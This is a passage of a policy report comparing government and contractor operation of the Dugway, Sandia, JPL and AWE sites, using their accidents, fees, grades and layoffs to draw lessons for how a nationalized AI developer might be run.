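The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which tests defenses against biological and chemical weapons, is owned and run by the government. In May 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample from Dugway that was supposed to contain only dead bacteria. Dugway had been irradiating such samples to kill the bacteria and then shipping them for more than a decade. That July, a Defense Department review found that live anthrax had gone to at least 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries. Nobody became ill, but some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

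The review found that scientists had no agreed standard for how much radiation to use on the spores or how to test whether it had killed them. Dugway tested too little of each batch to detect a few surviving spores. More than half the batches that investigators rechecked contained live anthrax, which should have led Dugway to question its methods much earlier. An Army investigation later blamed complacency at Dugway and identified 12 people who might deserve discipline, though it held no single person responsible for the shipments.

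As in the waste drum accident, a laboratory used a flawed procedure and then certified the result, and the organization receiving the material trusted the certificate. Dugway's staff worked directly for the government, but that did not prevent the mistake.

Government-run organizations other than Dugway have also had accidents and security failures. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that its staff might have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax after failing to confirm that they had killed it. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were on board, and nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

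These cases show that government operation does not reliably prevent such failures. They don't show whether contractor-run or government-run sites fail more often, because they are well-known examples rather than a representative sample. Nobody has compared accident rates at the two kinds of site doing the same work. For plutonium cores, that comparison isn't possible within the United States, because no government-run site there makes them.

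### Divided responsibility or unavoidable hazards

Critics argue that contractor operation lets the operator blame the government for setting the requirements and the budget, and lets the government blame the operator it paid to manage the site. The clearest example is Y-12, where federal officials saw the broken equipment but thought repairing it was the contractor's responsibility. Until Congress changed the law in 2005, the University of California was also exempt from civil penalties for breaking nuclear safety rules at the laboratories it ran.

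Accountability seems to depend on whether senior officials are willing to use their powers, although direct government control can make it easier to remove the people in charge. After the 2007 missile flight and another mistake with nuclear equipment, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out both the Air Force's civilian head and its top general. But Bodman dismissed the head of NNSA even though contractors ran its laboratories, and the Army took more than six months to identify possible culprits at Dugway, which it runs itself.

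The opposing view is that some work is too complicated for any manager to make completely safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when the parts of a system interact in unexpected ways and problems spread quickly, serious accidents are eventually inevitable. He also warned that adding safety devices can make such a system harder to understand. Similar problems have recurred at Los Alamos under three operators, which gives this view some support.

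But Perrow's theory fits the main cases poorly. NNSA knew in 2005 that the criticality program was deficient, and a chemist could have warned the laboratory against mixing nitrate salts with organic material. Recurring problems under three operators also don't prove that the hazard is to blame, because the old building, most of the workforce and the sponsor stayed the same too. Livermore's operator had nearly the same parent organizations as the Los Alamos operator, yet in 2017 Los Alamos was the only weapons site the government judged deficient in controlling the risk of a chain reaction. Livermore had less plutonium by then, which made its task easier.

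The Navy's nuclear propulsion program is better evidence that management matters. Contractors run its laboratories, as they run Los Alamos, and the program reports no reactor accident since its first submarine went to sea in 1955. Its federal headquarters has a large staff of nuclear engineers who closely examine the contractors' technical decisions, and its director normally serves for eight years. Reactors are easier to standardize than plutonium research, so NNSA could not simply copy the program. Still, a contractor-run site can be very safe when the government understands the work and insists on correcting problems.

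NNSA's local office at Los Alamos had much less expertise. In 2017 it had one criticality specialist to oversee the whole laboratory. A government that nationalized an AI developer would need its own experts to judge the operator's safety claims. These experts would be civil servants, so federal pay limits would apply to them even if a contractor ran the laboratory.

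## Sandia under three operators

Sandia National Laboratories designs most of the nonnuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, such as fuzes, firing systems and the locks that prevent unauthorized use. Three companies have run it since 1949, while its core job and main site in Albuquerque, New Mexico, have stayed the same. Sandia therefore comes closer than any other laboratory to a test of how much the operator matters.

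| Parent company | Years | How it got the contract | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1949–1993 | Request from President Truman | None |
| Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin | 1993–2017 | Competition | $27.1 million (fiscal 2012) |
| Honeywell | Since 2017 | Competition | $42.8 million (fiscal 2023) |

### AT&T's no-profit contract

Sandia began as the division of Los Alamos that turned bomb designs into weapons the military could store and use. On May 13, 1949, President Truman asked AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, to take it over. In his letter, quoted in a visual history by Sandia National Laboratories, Truman called this an opportunity for "exceptional service in the national interest."

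*The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission valued the technical skill of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, and the manufacturing experience of its subsidiary Western Electric. But the Justice Department had sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, so the government was asking for the company's help while trying to break it up. Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* describes almost six months of negotiation and hesitation before AT&T took over Sandia on November 1.

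AT&T ran the laboratory on what Furman (1988), in *Contracting in the National Interest*, calls a no-profit, no-fee basis, meaning the government repaid only its costs. A Western Electric subsidiary called Sandia Corporation employed the staff. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the founders modeled the laboratory on Bell Labs, where researchers were supposed to develop things a factory could make.

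AT&T also supplied managers. Morgan Sparks, who led Sandia from 1972 to 1981, had helped develop the transistor at Bell Labs. Under AT&T, Sandia engineers invented the modern clean room, which chip factories still use, and developed coded locks for nuclear weapons.

In 1991, when AT&T ran Sandia, federal inspectors found many shortcomings in the laboratory's safety and environmental practices, as they did at other laboratories in those years. Another problem was largely outside AT&T's control, because only the government could withdraw weapons from service. In 1974 a Sandia vice president warned the government that some older bombs might not be safe in an accident, yet some of them stayed in service until about 1990.

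In May 1992 AT&T announced that it would not seek another contract to run Sandia. With the Cold War over, it wanted to leave nuclear weapons work and concentrate on telecommunications, according to Physics Today's *To Replace AT&T at Sandia, DOE Picks Martin Marietta*. AT&T received no fee for running the laboratory, so it had none to lose by leaving. A technology company that agreed to run a nationalized AI laboratory as a public service might also leave once its own business needed its attention more.

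*AT&T's Departure* (Sandia Lab News, 1992) reported that Sandia's president, Al Narath, told staff that most of them should not expect drastic changes in their daily work. Narath based this on the experience of other laboratories that had changed operators.

### Martin Marietta and Lockheed Martin

The Energy Department invited proposals from 140 organizations and received fewer than 30 bids, Physics Today reported. The department chose Martin Marietta, a defense company, for a five-year term starting October 1, 1993, according to Sandia Lab News' *DOE Picks Martin Marietta to Manage Sandia* (1993). Martin Marietta took over Sandia Corporation itself, so the staff kept the same employer under a new owner. Narath stayed on as president. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995 to form Lockheed Martin.

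The laboratory's work changed more than its management did. The United States had stopped explosive nuclear testing the year before, and the department was closing weapons factories. When it decided to close a Florida plant, it moved neutron generator production to Sandia, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia had mainly designed components, and now it had to manufacture some of them too.

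Lockheed Martin's contribution is harder to identify than AT&T's. When the department renewed the contract in 1998, C. Paul Robinson, then Sandia's president, praised the company as a corporate role model and said it had donated major portions of its fee to local communities, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Robinson worked for a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, and his praise is little evidence of the company's influence on engineering. The company did know the field, since it built the Trident missiles that carry some of the warheads Sandia works on.

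In Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Confirms Sandia M&O Bid*, a spokesman credited the company with finishing its work on five major weapon life-extension programs on time and on budget. NNSA's evaluations were favorable but less glowing. NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories* reports that the laboratory met 116 of 118 major milestones in fiscal 2011, but faults the operator for being slow to tell headquarters about funding shortfalls in the B61 bomb program.

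Shawn Carpenter, a security analyst at Sandia, traced intruders in the lab's network to computers abroad and shared his findings with the FBI. Sandia fired him in 2005. Two years later a jury found the firing wrongful and awarded him more than $4 million.

Unlike AT&T, Lockheed Martin earned a fee, and over time more of it became guaranteed. A contract extension in May 2014 raised the fixed fee by $6.7 million, to $25 million a year, and reduced the amount that depended on performance (Jacobson, 2014, *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee*). NNSA moved toward fixed fees at Sandia a year before the 2015 Commission recommended them.

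### Lobbying with federal money

Lockheed Martin won the Sandia contract in a competition only once, in 1993. As one renewal neared its end in 2012, it tried to avoid another competition. Federal Times' *Lockheed pays $4.8M to settle illegal lobbying claim* (2015) reports an inspector general's finding that Sandia Corporation had used federal funds to set up an in-house team to plan for an extension. The company wanted seven more years and hired a former New Mexico congresswoman to help, according to The Day's *Lockheed Martin pays $4.7 million to settle charges*. *Lab manager settles lobbying claims with $4.8M payment* reports that one consultant suggested telling officials that competition was not in the government's best interest.

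The inspector general's restricted report, completed about nine months before the settlement, said that the campaign had targeted senior Obama administration officials and key members of Congress, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Federal law prohibits using federal money for such lobbying.

In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 to resolve allegations that it had used public funds to lobby Congress between 2008 and 2012. It did not admit liability, according to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015). Sandia said it had believed at the time that the spending was allowed, but conceded that it had acted "too early and too independently." The money came out of Lockheed Martin's fee of $26 million, according to Chemistry World's *Lockheed Martin subsidiary allegedly misappropriated public funds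 to lobby Congress*, so the settlement cost Lockheed Martin a little over two months' fee.

The company kept the contract for another four years and seven months after September 2012, through several shorter extensions rather than the seven-year one its campaign had sought. At $26 million a year, its fees for that period would total about $120 million. The lobbying may have played no part in these extensions, because NNSA was reviewing how it managed all three weapons laboratories and had not prepared a competition in time. Even so, the penalty was small compared with what an operator could gain by avoiding a competition.

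The settlement did not keep Lockheed Martin from bidding again. Defense Daily's *NNSA Releases Sandia Sources Sought, Extends Lockheed Contract to April 2017* reported the plan for an open competition, which the company entered and lost.

### Honeywell

In December 2016 NNSA chose National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary supported by Northrop Grumman and a consortium of research universities, to run the laboratory. NNSA valued the contract at $2.6 billion a year for up to ten years. In May 2017 the new company replaced Sandia Corporation as operator and employer. Its first director, Stephen Younger, came from outside Sandia and had run the contractor at the Nevada nuclear test site.

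When Honeywell took over Sandia, it already ran the Kansas City factory that makes most of the nonnuclear parts Sandia designs. Running both sites partly restored what the government had wanted from AT&T, a parent with experience in both design and manufacturing. For example, NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a joint plan between the laboratory and the factory for testing equipment for a new trailer that will carry nuclear weapons. NNSA expected the plan to save about two years. The two sites also set up a center for making prototypes quickly.

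Having the same parent company did not prevent expensive mistakes, though. Sandia overlooked a requirement for a firing system until late in preparations for production, and this delayed work at Kansas City, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2024). Sandia also delivered some component designs and hardware late, which held up other sites.

A larger problem began before Honeywell arrived. In 2019 NNSA told Congress that certain commercial capacitors, inexpensive parts that store electric charge, might not last long enough for use in two upgraded weapons. Replacing them delayed both programs by about a year and a half and was expected to cost up to roughly $850 million. Lockheed Martin ran Sandia for most of the design work, and NNSA had to approve the designs, but the problem was found under Honeywell. It is hard to use a yearly grade to assign responsibility for a mistake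 that takes so long to appear.

Honeywell's subsidiary has had clear successes too. It finished all the hardware for one of the two weapons, an upgrade of the W88 warhead, six months ahead of schedule. In fiscal 2025 it delivered the first unit of a new fuze for a missile warhead, and the Air Force approved full-rate production. The laboratory also reported 90 patents and 10 commercial licenses that year.

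Construction and safety have been less consistent. In fiscal 2023 the weapons trailer missed its requirements for cost, schedule and technical performance, and a project to shrink a high-security area went well over budget, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Performance Evaluation Summary*. By fiscal 2025, NNSA thought the trailer was making better progress than expected. Federal inspectors have questioned whether Sandia's programs for managing safety systems could ensure safe operation of its research reactor, according to Defense Daily's *Inspection Turns Up Safety System Concerns at Sandia's Annular Core Reactor*. In fiscal 2025 the operator found problems in the safety analysis for the reactor, restricted its use and informed NNSA.

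Honeywell earns more than Lockheed Martin did, and little of its fee depends on the yearly grade. In fiscal 2023, $34.1 million of a possible $43.7 million fee was fixed, including $10.2 million for work that Sandia did for other customers. The company lost $885,000, or 2 percent of the total, for all the year's problems.

### The grades and the next contract

The table below compares Sandia's yearly grades under Lockheed Martin, for the years in which NNSA gives a separate award fee, with its latest four under Honeywell. The fiscal 2022 grade comes from NNSA's *FY2022 Performance Evaluation Summary* (2023).

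| Fiscal year | Parent company | Share of award fee earned | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Lockheed Martin | 86.7% | Very Good |
| 2007 | Lockheed Martin | 91.1% | Excellent |
| 2008 | Lockheed Martin | 77.5% | Very Good |
| 2009 | Lockheed Martin | 82% | Very Good |
| 2010 | Lockheed Martin | 85.6% | Very Good |
| 2011 | Lockheed Martin | 85.3% | Very Good |
| 2022 | Honeywell | 89% | Very Good |
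| 2023 | Honeywell | 91% | Excellent |
| 2024 | Honeywell | 93% | Excellent |
| 2025 | Honeywell | 92% | Excellent |

Lockheed Martin averaged about 85 percent in these years and Honeywell about 91 percent. This is weak evidence that Honeywell is the better operator, because NNSA now gives nearly all its contractors about 90 percent and the goals it grades have changed since Lockheed Martin's time.

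The written comments suggest more continuity than the scores do. In each year from 2023 to 2025, NNSA found that Sandia's internal checks did not consistently identify problems early or show results. It had made a similar complaint in 2011, when it said Lockheed Martin had been slow to report the B61 shortfalls.

NNSA seemed satisfied enough with Honeywell to keep it for another five years. In April 2022 the agency used all five of the contract's option years at once, as *NNSA makes early call to lock in Honeywell subsidiary to manage Sandia* (Leone, 2022) reported. The contract now ends on April 30, 2027, with no options left, according to the Department of Energy's list of July 2026. That list can be out of date; it still gave September 2026 as the end of the Livermore contract, which NNSA had already extended to 2031.

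NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* provisionally schedules the next competition for Sandia for fiscal 2036. As at Los Alamos, the energy secretary would have to approve extending the contract that long. If NNSA follows that schedule, Honeywell will have run Sandia for almost two decades after winning one competition. Sandia is very unlikely to have a new operator by May 2027, because the previous competition allowed four months for the handover alone.

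### How much the operator mattered

Sandia kept designing weapon components under AT&T, which took no fee, and under Lockheed Martin and Honeywell, which did. That is fairly good evidence that competent management does not require a large fee. It does not show that AT&T was a better operator than its successors, because they had different jobs. AT&T ran Sandia while the government was still ordering and testing new weapon designs. Lockheed Martin took over as the weapons complex shrank, and from 2000 it answered to a new agency, NNSA. Honeywell has had to run several weapons programs at once, with far more money. Gibson (2026), Sandia's deputy director, put the lab's fiscal 2026 budget at $5.3 billion, about twice the yearly value NNSA had placed on the contract ten years earlier.

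Most of the staff also stayed when the operator changed, so each company inherited the skills and mistakes of its predecessor. A better test would compare two operators running similar laboratories in the same years. Los Alamos and Livermore come closer to that, but their operators had nearly the same parent companies from 2007 to 2018.

The comparison is more useful for showing how to change operators. When the government replaced AT&T in 1993, ownership of Sandia Corporation passed to Martin Marietta, and the staff kept the same employer. This avoided the change of employer that hurt morale at Los Alamos in 2006. A government that nationalized an AI developer could put the staff in a separate company from the start, so that they could keep the same employer if the operator later changed.

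## The Jet Propulsion Laboratory under Caltech

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) near Los Angeles builds and operates robotic spacecraft for NASA. It is the agency's only federally funded research and development center, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has run it since the 1930s. Between 2023 and 2025 the laboratory lost almost a third of its staff. In 2026 NASA decided to open the contract to competition for the first time.

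### How JPL differs from other NASA centers

Civil servants run NASA's other main centers, with a great deal of help from contractors, but at JPL even the director is a Caltech employee. According to NASA, the current contract began in October 2018 with a five-year term and five one-year options, and could be worth up to $30 billion. Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026) calls it NASA's largest contract, at about $2.4 billion a year. Caltech receives a fixed fee.

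NASA assigns some large missions to JPL directly, and JPL wins others in competitions, often as a partner of an outside scientist. JPL's employees charge most of their time to particular projects, so when a project ends or loses its funding, the laboratory has to find them other work or cut jobs. By contrast, NASA has to keep paying the civil servants at its own centers whether or not those centers win the next mission.

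### Three missions and what they cost

JPL built the first American satellite and the first spacecraft to leave the region dominated by the solar wind. L.A. Material credits it with designing and operating all but one of the six rovers that have landed on Mars. JPL also manages the Deep Space Network, the large antennas that NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft.

The Curiosity rover launched in 2011, two years late, and its cost rose from about $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. NASA planned for it to work on Mars for about two years, but it has lasted more than a decade. Perseverance, which reused much of Curiosity's design, launched on time in 2020 and cost about $2.7 billion. Europa Clipper, which will study a moon of Jupiter, launched in 2024 at a cost of about $5.2 billion. Curiosity's cost growth was in the same range as that of some Energy Department construction projects, but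 JPL delivered a working rover.

### The missed Psyche launch

Psyche is a mission of about $1 billion to a metal-rich asteroid of the same name. A scientist at Arizona State University led the winning proposal and chose JPL to manage the project. In June 2022, NASA called off the launch planned for that September because the team had run out of time to test the guidance software. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Keeps Psyche, But VERITAS Pays the Price* notes that the software was not known to be faulty.

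NASA and JPL appointed an independent board led by Thomas Young, a retired NASA and Lockheed Martin official. The board interviewed 77 people. Five of its 16 members worked at JPL and another was a Caltech professor, but the board blamed many of Psyche's problems on the laboratory as a whole. NASA's *Psyche IRB Recommendations* (2022) contains the board's findings and the official responses.

The board found that JPL had taken on more work than its staff could do. It was developing six large projects and many smaller ones at once, the heaviest workload in its history. Psyche had no chief engineer and no engineer in overall charge of guidance. Some of its managers were inexperienced, others were doing unfamiliar jobs, and many staff were burned out. The final version of the guidance software arrived about eight months late. The team also had about 1,000 requirements left to verify, so the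 launch might have slipped even if the software had arrived on time.

Employees had warned their managers, who often wanted proof of a problem before they would change the plan. Nobody used the formal procedure for technical dissent. The project's risk charts showed many yellow warnings but no red ones, and interviews suggested that project managers were reluctant to use red. Remote work during the pandemic made these problems worse. Team members exchanged valuable information about the project at a Christmas party in 2021, when they met in person for the first time in more than a year and a half.

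NASA's own checks failed too. A separate group of reviewers had identified the schedule as a risk at three successive reviews. JPL replied that it had dealt with the problem, and NASA headquarters accepted this.

Part of the delay came from a misunderstanding with Maxar, which built the body of the spacecraft under a fixed-price contract. JPL and Maxar had different ideas of what Maxar's simulation software would do and discovered this late. The board concluded that a fixed price works only if both sides understand in detail what the supplier will deliver.

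The board also told Caltech to conduct more rigorous annual reviews of the laboratory and its director and to learn more about the laboratory's problems. Supporters of contractor operation expect an experienced university to provide an extra layer of supervision. Caltech had operated JPL for more than 80 years and still did not catch the problem in time.

NASA and JPL accepted the recommendations, some only in general terms. JPL added experienced leaders to Psyche and promised to recruit more aggressively. NASA postponed VERITAS, a JPL mission to Venus, by about three years to free engineers and money, so problems on another project delayed the VERITAS scientists.

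According to JPL, the board checked on progress in May 2023 and called the leadership of the lab's response "world class" and the lab's efforts to hire and keep engineers "exceptional." Psyche launched that October. Because the launch was delayed, the spacecraft is due to reach the asteroid in 2029 instead of 2026.

### Mars Sample Return

JPL's largest project, Mars Sample Return, was in deeper trouble by then. Perseverance has been collecting rock samples on Mars and sealing them in tubes. Under the plan, a lander would collect the tubes and launch them into orbit around Mars, where a European spacecraft would pick them up and carry them to Earth. Casey Dreier, The Planetary Society's head of space policy, pointed out in an interview for the society's *What happened with Psyche?* that the project was spending more each year than NASA's whole division for studying the Sun.

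In 2023 NASA appointed an independent board, led by its former director of Mars exploration, Orlando Figueroa, to review Mars Sample Return. The board's *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Independent Review Board-2 Final Report* (2023) compares several estimates of the American share of the cost.

| Estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| NASA's original limit | Less than $3 billion |
| Program estimate, July 2022 | $5.9 billion |
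| NASA's budget estimate, early 2023 | $5.6 billion |
| Program estimate, May 2023 | $7.2 billion |
| Board's estimate, launches in 2030 | $8.0–9.6 billion |
| Board's estimate, alternative designs | $8.4–10.9 billion |

The board put the chance of launching in 2027 and 2028, as planned, at "near zero." It estimated a 50 percent chance that $8.0 billion would be enough for launches in 2030, and an 80 percent chance that $9.6 billion would be. The project would need more than $1 billion a year for at least three years.

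Figueroa's board held NASA responsible for much of this. The agency had set unrealistic budgets and dates from the beginning, and had divided the work among several centers without making clear who was in charge. In 2020, an earlier board had already judged the plans almost impossible to carry out. Figueroa's board wanted NASA to reorganize the program but keep JPL in charge of making the parts work together. One of its members, Gentry Lee, was a chief engineer at JPL, but the recommendation also fits the board's view that the main faults lay outside JPL.

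NASA delayed the project's next phase of development, SpaceNews reported. In April 2024, NASA Administrator Bill Nelson said that $11 billion was too much to spend and 2040 was too late for the samples to arrive. He asked companies and all of NASA's centers for cheaper designs, so JPL had to compete for its own project. In January 2025 he left the choice between two designs to the next administration, which proposed canceling the program. Congress rejected most of the administration's other proposed cuts to NASA, but the funding law it passed in January 2026 ended support for the existing program, leaving the samples on Mars. The law provided $110 million for future Mars missions.

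### The layoffs

JPL began cutting staff long before Congress made that decision. In early 2024 the House wanted to give Mars Sample Return $949 million for the year, while the Senate wanted to give it $300 million. NASA told JPL to plan for the lower figure, down from $822 million the year before. The laboratory announced layoffs on February 6 and told the affected employees the next day. A month later Congress passed the final law, which let NASA spend any amount between the two figures.

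| Date | Employees laid off | Share of staff | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 530 | 8% | Expected cut to Mars Sample Return |
| November 2024 | About 325 | 5% | Lower expected budget for fiscal 2025 |
| October 2025 | About 550 | 11% | Reorganization |

The Miami Herald's *Political play or budget fix?* reports that JPL's staff fell from about 6,500 in 2023 to 4,500 in 2025. The three rounds of layoffs account for about 1,400 of those 2,000 jobs, and people who left for other reasons account for the rest.

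JPL's first big layoff came only 15 months after the Psyche board reported that the lab had too few experienced people. The board's list of ways to match staff to workload had included aggressive hiring and accepting the risk of layoffs. NASA endorsed the board's call for more recruitment but did not promise to fund the new positions if a large mission lost its budget.

### What contractor status changed

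The layoff rules for federal civil servants did not apply to JPL, so it could choose whom to keep according to the skills it needed. Under those rules, an agency normally has to give employees 60 days' notice and rank them by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. Some employees can also claim the job of a colleague with less seniority.

But NASA's other centers shrank too, even though their employees had civil service status. In 2025 nearly 4,000 of the agency's roughly 18,000 civil servants agreed to leave, most of them under a government-wide program that paid people to resign. That was about 22 percent of the workforce, compared with 31 percent at JPL over two years. The civil servants could refuse the offer, though some may have accepted it because they feared being laid off later. Those who stayed also faced disruption. Eisner (2026), in *NASA rushed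 engineers out of their labs*, reports complaints from NASA employees that abrupt relocations had cost them equipment and colleagues they needed to build spacecraft.

The bigger difference was that JPL itself had to absorb the loss of a project. When Mars Sample Return lost its funding, JPL had no guaranteed money for its payroll. This kept NASA from paying for idle staff, but it broke up teams that would be hard to rebuild. The Psyche board had warned that replacing lost expertise takes several years of training and mentoring.

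Contractor status did not let JPL match private pay either. The laboratory does not have to follow the federal pay scale, but its salaries come out of NASA's budget. In 2022 the board found that space companies were offering substantially higher salaries and hiring experienced engineers away from JPL and other NASA centers. Many of these companies were close enough that engineers could switch jobs without moving. Social media companies were recruiting from the same pool. JPL had the most trouble keeping people in software, guidance and systems engineering, and its projects were short of these specialists.

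A nationalized AI developer would be more exposed to this competition, because the gap between the pay government budgets allow and the pay AI companies offer is much larger. It might be less exposed to sudden layoffs if it had several sources of funding, but a laboratory built around one very expensive training program would be about as exposed as JPL was with Mars Sample Return.

### The first competition for the contract

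On May 22, 2026, NASA (2026) announced that it would open the next contract to competition, with the new term starting when Caltech's contract ends on September 30, 2028. NASA reasoned that the space industry's growth may have produced other organizations able to run the laboratory. The laboratory will remain at its current site.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that the agency could have flown more missions with the money it had lost to cancellations and cost overruns. He wanted to examine JPL's management costs and overhead, and had called its contract "very expensive" in a memo written before he took office. Dreier told the Los Angeles Times that competition was not necessarily bad, but he doubted that this administration would run a fair one, given its attempts to cut science funding and its treatment of states that voted against the president.

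The two review boards' findings only partly support Isaacman's case. JPL's managers failed to see how far behind Psyche was, and a new operator might supervise them better. But it could not have corrected the budget NASA set for Mars Sample Return or stopped the agency from giving the laboratory more missions than it could staff.

Caltech intends to bid. Its president at the time, Thomas Rosenbaum, and JPL's director, Dave Gallagher, said in a memo, *JPL Prime Contract Update* (2026), that the university had set up a team for the bid in 2025. They also pointed to the laboratory's restructuring and cost cuts over the previous year. Gallagher had replaced Laurie Leshin in June 2025, and Ray Jayawardhana succeeded Rosenbaum in July 2026, according to JPL's *Caltech Welcomes Astrophysicist Ray Jayawardhana as New President* (2026).

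Lockheed Martin, Boeing, the research nonprofit MITRE and several universities registered for a NASA briefing on the contract in July 2025. The University of Southern California is considering a role. The Planetary Society's *JPL at 90* reported in November 2026 that Texas A&M, one of the partners that run Los Alamos, had submitted a bid. The submission was probably an expression of interest, because NASA has not yet asked for proposals.

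NASA's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Competitive Procurement* (2026) shows that the agency released a draft description of the work in September and invited interested organizations to JPL in October. It plans to receive proposals in the third quarter of 2027 and choose a winner in early 2028. That would leave six to nine months for a handover, compared with four at Sandia in 2017. JPL expects to launch as many as five missions in 2028, so a new operator could take over during its busiest year.

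## Britain's return of the Atomic Weapons Establishment to state control

Contractors ran Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) from 1993 until 2021, when the state took back control. AWE designs, makes and maintains British nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in southern England.

### The contracts of 1993 and 1999

The state ran the establishment until 1993. The Ministry of Defence then hired Hunting-BRAE, a consortium led by a British engineering company, to operate the sites, which the government continued to own. In 1999, after a competition, the ministry awarded a 25-year contract to another consortium, AWE Management Ltd, according to the defense secretary who later ended the contract (Wallace 2020). An American research center's agreement can run for at most five years before renewal.

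By 2020 Lockheed Martin, which had also run Sandia until 2017, owned 51 percent of the consortium. The engineering company Jacobs and the outsourcing company Serco each owned 24.5 percent. The consortium owned AWE plc, which employed the staff and held the nuclear site licenses, so the government could change the operator without moving anyone to a new employer, as at Sandia.

The contract required the consortium to operate the sites and deliver the warhead program. Serco (2020) expected a profit of about £17 million that year from its share, which implies about £70 million for the whole consortium. *AWE to be nationalised by June 2021*, from the campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb, values the 25-year contract at £25.4 billion, or about £1 billion a year. On those figures, the owners earned roughly 7 percent of a year's spending, about four times the average fee available at the American Energy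 Department's laboratories in fiscal 2014. The comparison is rough because the British percentage is one year's expected profit divided by the contract's average annual value.

The consortium's performance was uneven. In 2013 the nuclear safety regulator placed Aldermaston under closer supervision because of its aging buildings and delays in replacing them. A court fined AWE £1 million in 2018 over a safety incident. But analysts quoted by Reuters said the consortium was meeting its targets again by 2020, after a poor period about five years earlier.

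### What the auditors found in 2020

The most detailed evidence on how contractor operation worked comes from the National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020). The office, which audits government spending for Parliament, examined three construction projects at contractor-run sites. One was MENSA, a new building at Burghfield for assembling and dismantling warheads.

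| Project | Operator | Original cost | Forecast cost, 2019 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENSA, Burghfield | AWE | £734 million | £1,806 million | 6.3 years |
| Reactor core factory, Derby | Rolls-Royce | £328 million | £474 million, excluding construction of a second building | 5.1 years |
| Submarine assembly buildings, Barrow | BAE Systems | £111 million | £240 million | 1.7 years |

Together the projects were £1.35 billion over their original estimates. The auditors attributed 48 percent of the increase, including nearly £400 million at MENSA, to the ministry's decision to start building before it had settled the requirements and designs. American officials had done much the same with the mixed-oxide plant.

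The auditors also criticized the terms of the contracts. The ministry bore the full cost of overruns, and its main suppliers had little reason to prevent them. AWE earned extra fees when MENSA fell behind. The ministry postponed some of the work to meet its yearly spending limits, and the contract rewarded AWE as if the postponed spending were a saving. The ministry also kept paying AWE's management fees during the delay. These payments contributed to a £97 million cost increase, according to the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's follow-up to the audit, *Defence Nuclear Infrastructure* (2020).

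Another problem came from the way Britain regulates these sites. The operator holds the nuclear license and designs a building to satisfy the safety regulator, while the ministry pays for it. Neither the operator nor the regulator had a legal duty to keep the cost down. All the parties accepted that some designs, including the blast doors at MENSA, were more elaborate than necessary.

The National Audit Office blamed the ministry for the overruns, citing weak oversight, badly designed contracts and a failure to learn from earlier projects. Auditors had reported similar mistakes more than 30 years before, when the state ran the warhead sites directly. The office did not conclude that contractor operation itself had caused the overruns, and its sample included no government-run project for comparison.

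Before ending the contract, the ministry had tried to improve it. In 2016 it renegotiated the terms to get more information about AWE's costs. AWE then moved 85 percent of its MENSA supply contracts to fixed or target prices. The auditors thought it was too early to say whether these changes would work, and the ministry ended the contract before the results were known.

### Why the ministry ended the contract

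In July 2019 the ministry used a contract clause that let it consider other ways of running AWE. On November 2, 2020, it gave the consortium notice under a "termination for convenience" clause, which did not require it to show that the consortium had failed. Wallace told Parliament that the existing arrangements had brought stability.

The official reasons were general. Jeremy Quin, a defense minister, said the change would simplify the ministry's relationship with AWE and make it easier to invest in staff, technology and buildings (Quin (2020), in *AWE*). The Ministry of Defence's *Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) Written Ministerial Statement* (2020) added that removing the commercial arrangements would improve the ministry's "agility," the advantage supporters of contractor operation usually claim for it. Neither statement included an estimate of the savings.

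Stephen Lovegrove, the ministry's top civil servant, gave a more specific reason in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee. He wrote that the contract had transferred risk to industry, and that ending it would return that risk to the ministry and give it more direct control (Lovegrove, 2020). This is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found that the ministry had paid for all of MENSA's overrun. The committee had warned seven months earlier that risk transfer in such contracts could be "illusory," because no private company can absorb the cost of a failed nuclear program. If the ministry was carrying the risk, it was paying the consortium about £70 million a year mainly for management.

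The government's announcement of a replacement warhead in February 2020 may also have influenced the decision. The warhead would require decades of new construction and repeated changes of plan. Under the contract, the ministry had to negotiate such changes with the consortium, and it had just learned how expensive a postponement could be.

Serco's shares fell 13 percent on the news that AWE would return to state control, and the company promised to help with the handover. Prospect, a union that represents many of AWE's specialists, initially concentrated on protecting jobs and conditions. On the day of the transfer, it complained in *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021) that managers had not consulted staff properly. AWE replied that it had worked closely with the unions since the announcement, according to Civil Service World's *Atomic Weapons Establishment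 transfer to public ownership dubbed 'complete shambles'*.

David Cullen, who directed the Nuclear Information Service, a research group critical of British nuclear weapons, doubted that the change would achieve much. He pointed out that AWE was on its third chief executive since 2016 and that the ministry, as the customer, had overseen its problems for years (Salisbury CND's *AWE renationalisation "is not a magic bullet"*).

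### What changed in July 2021

On July 1, 2021, the defense secretary became the sole shareholder of AWE plc. Much of the old structure remained.

| | Under the consortium | Since July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
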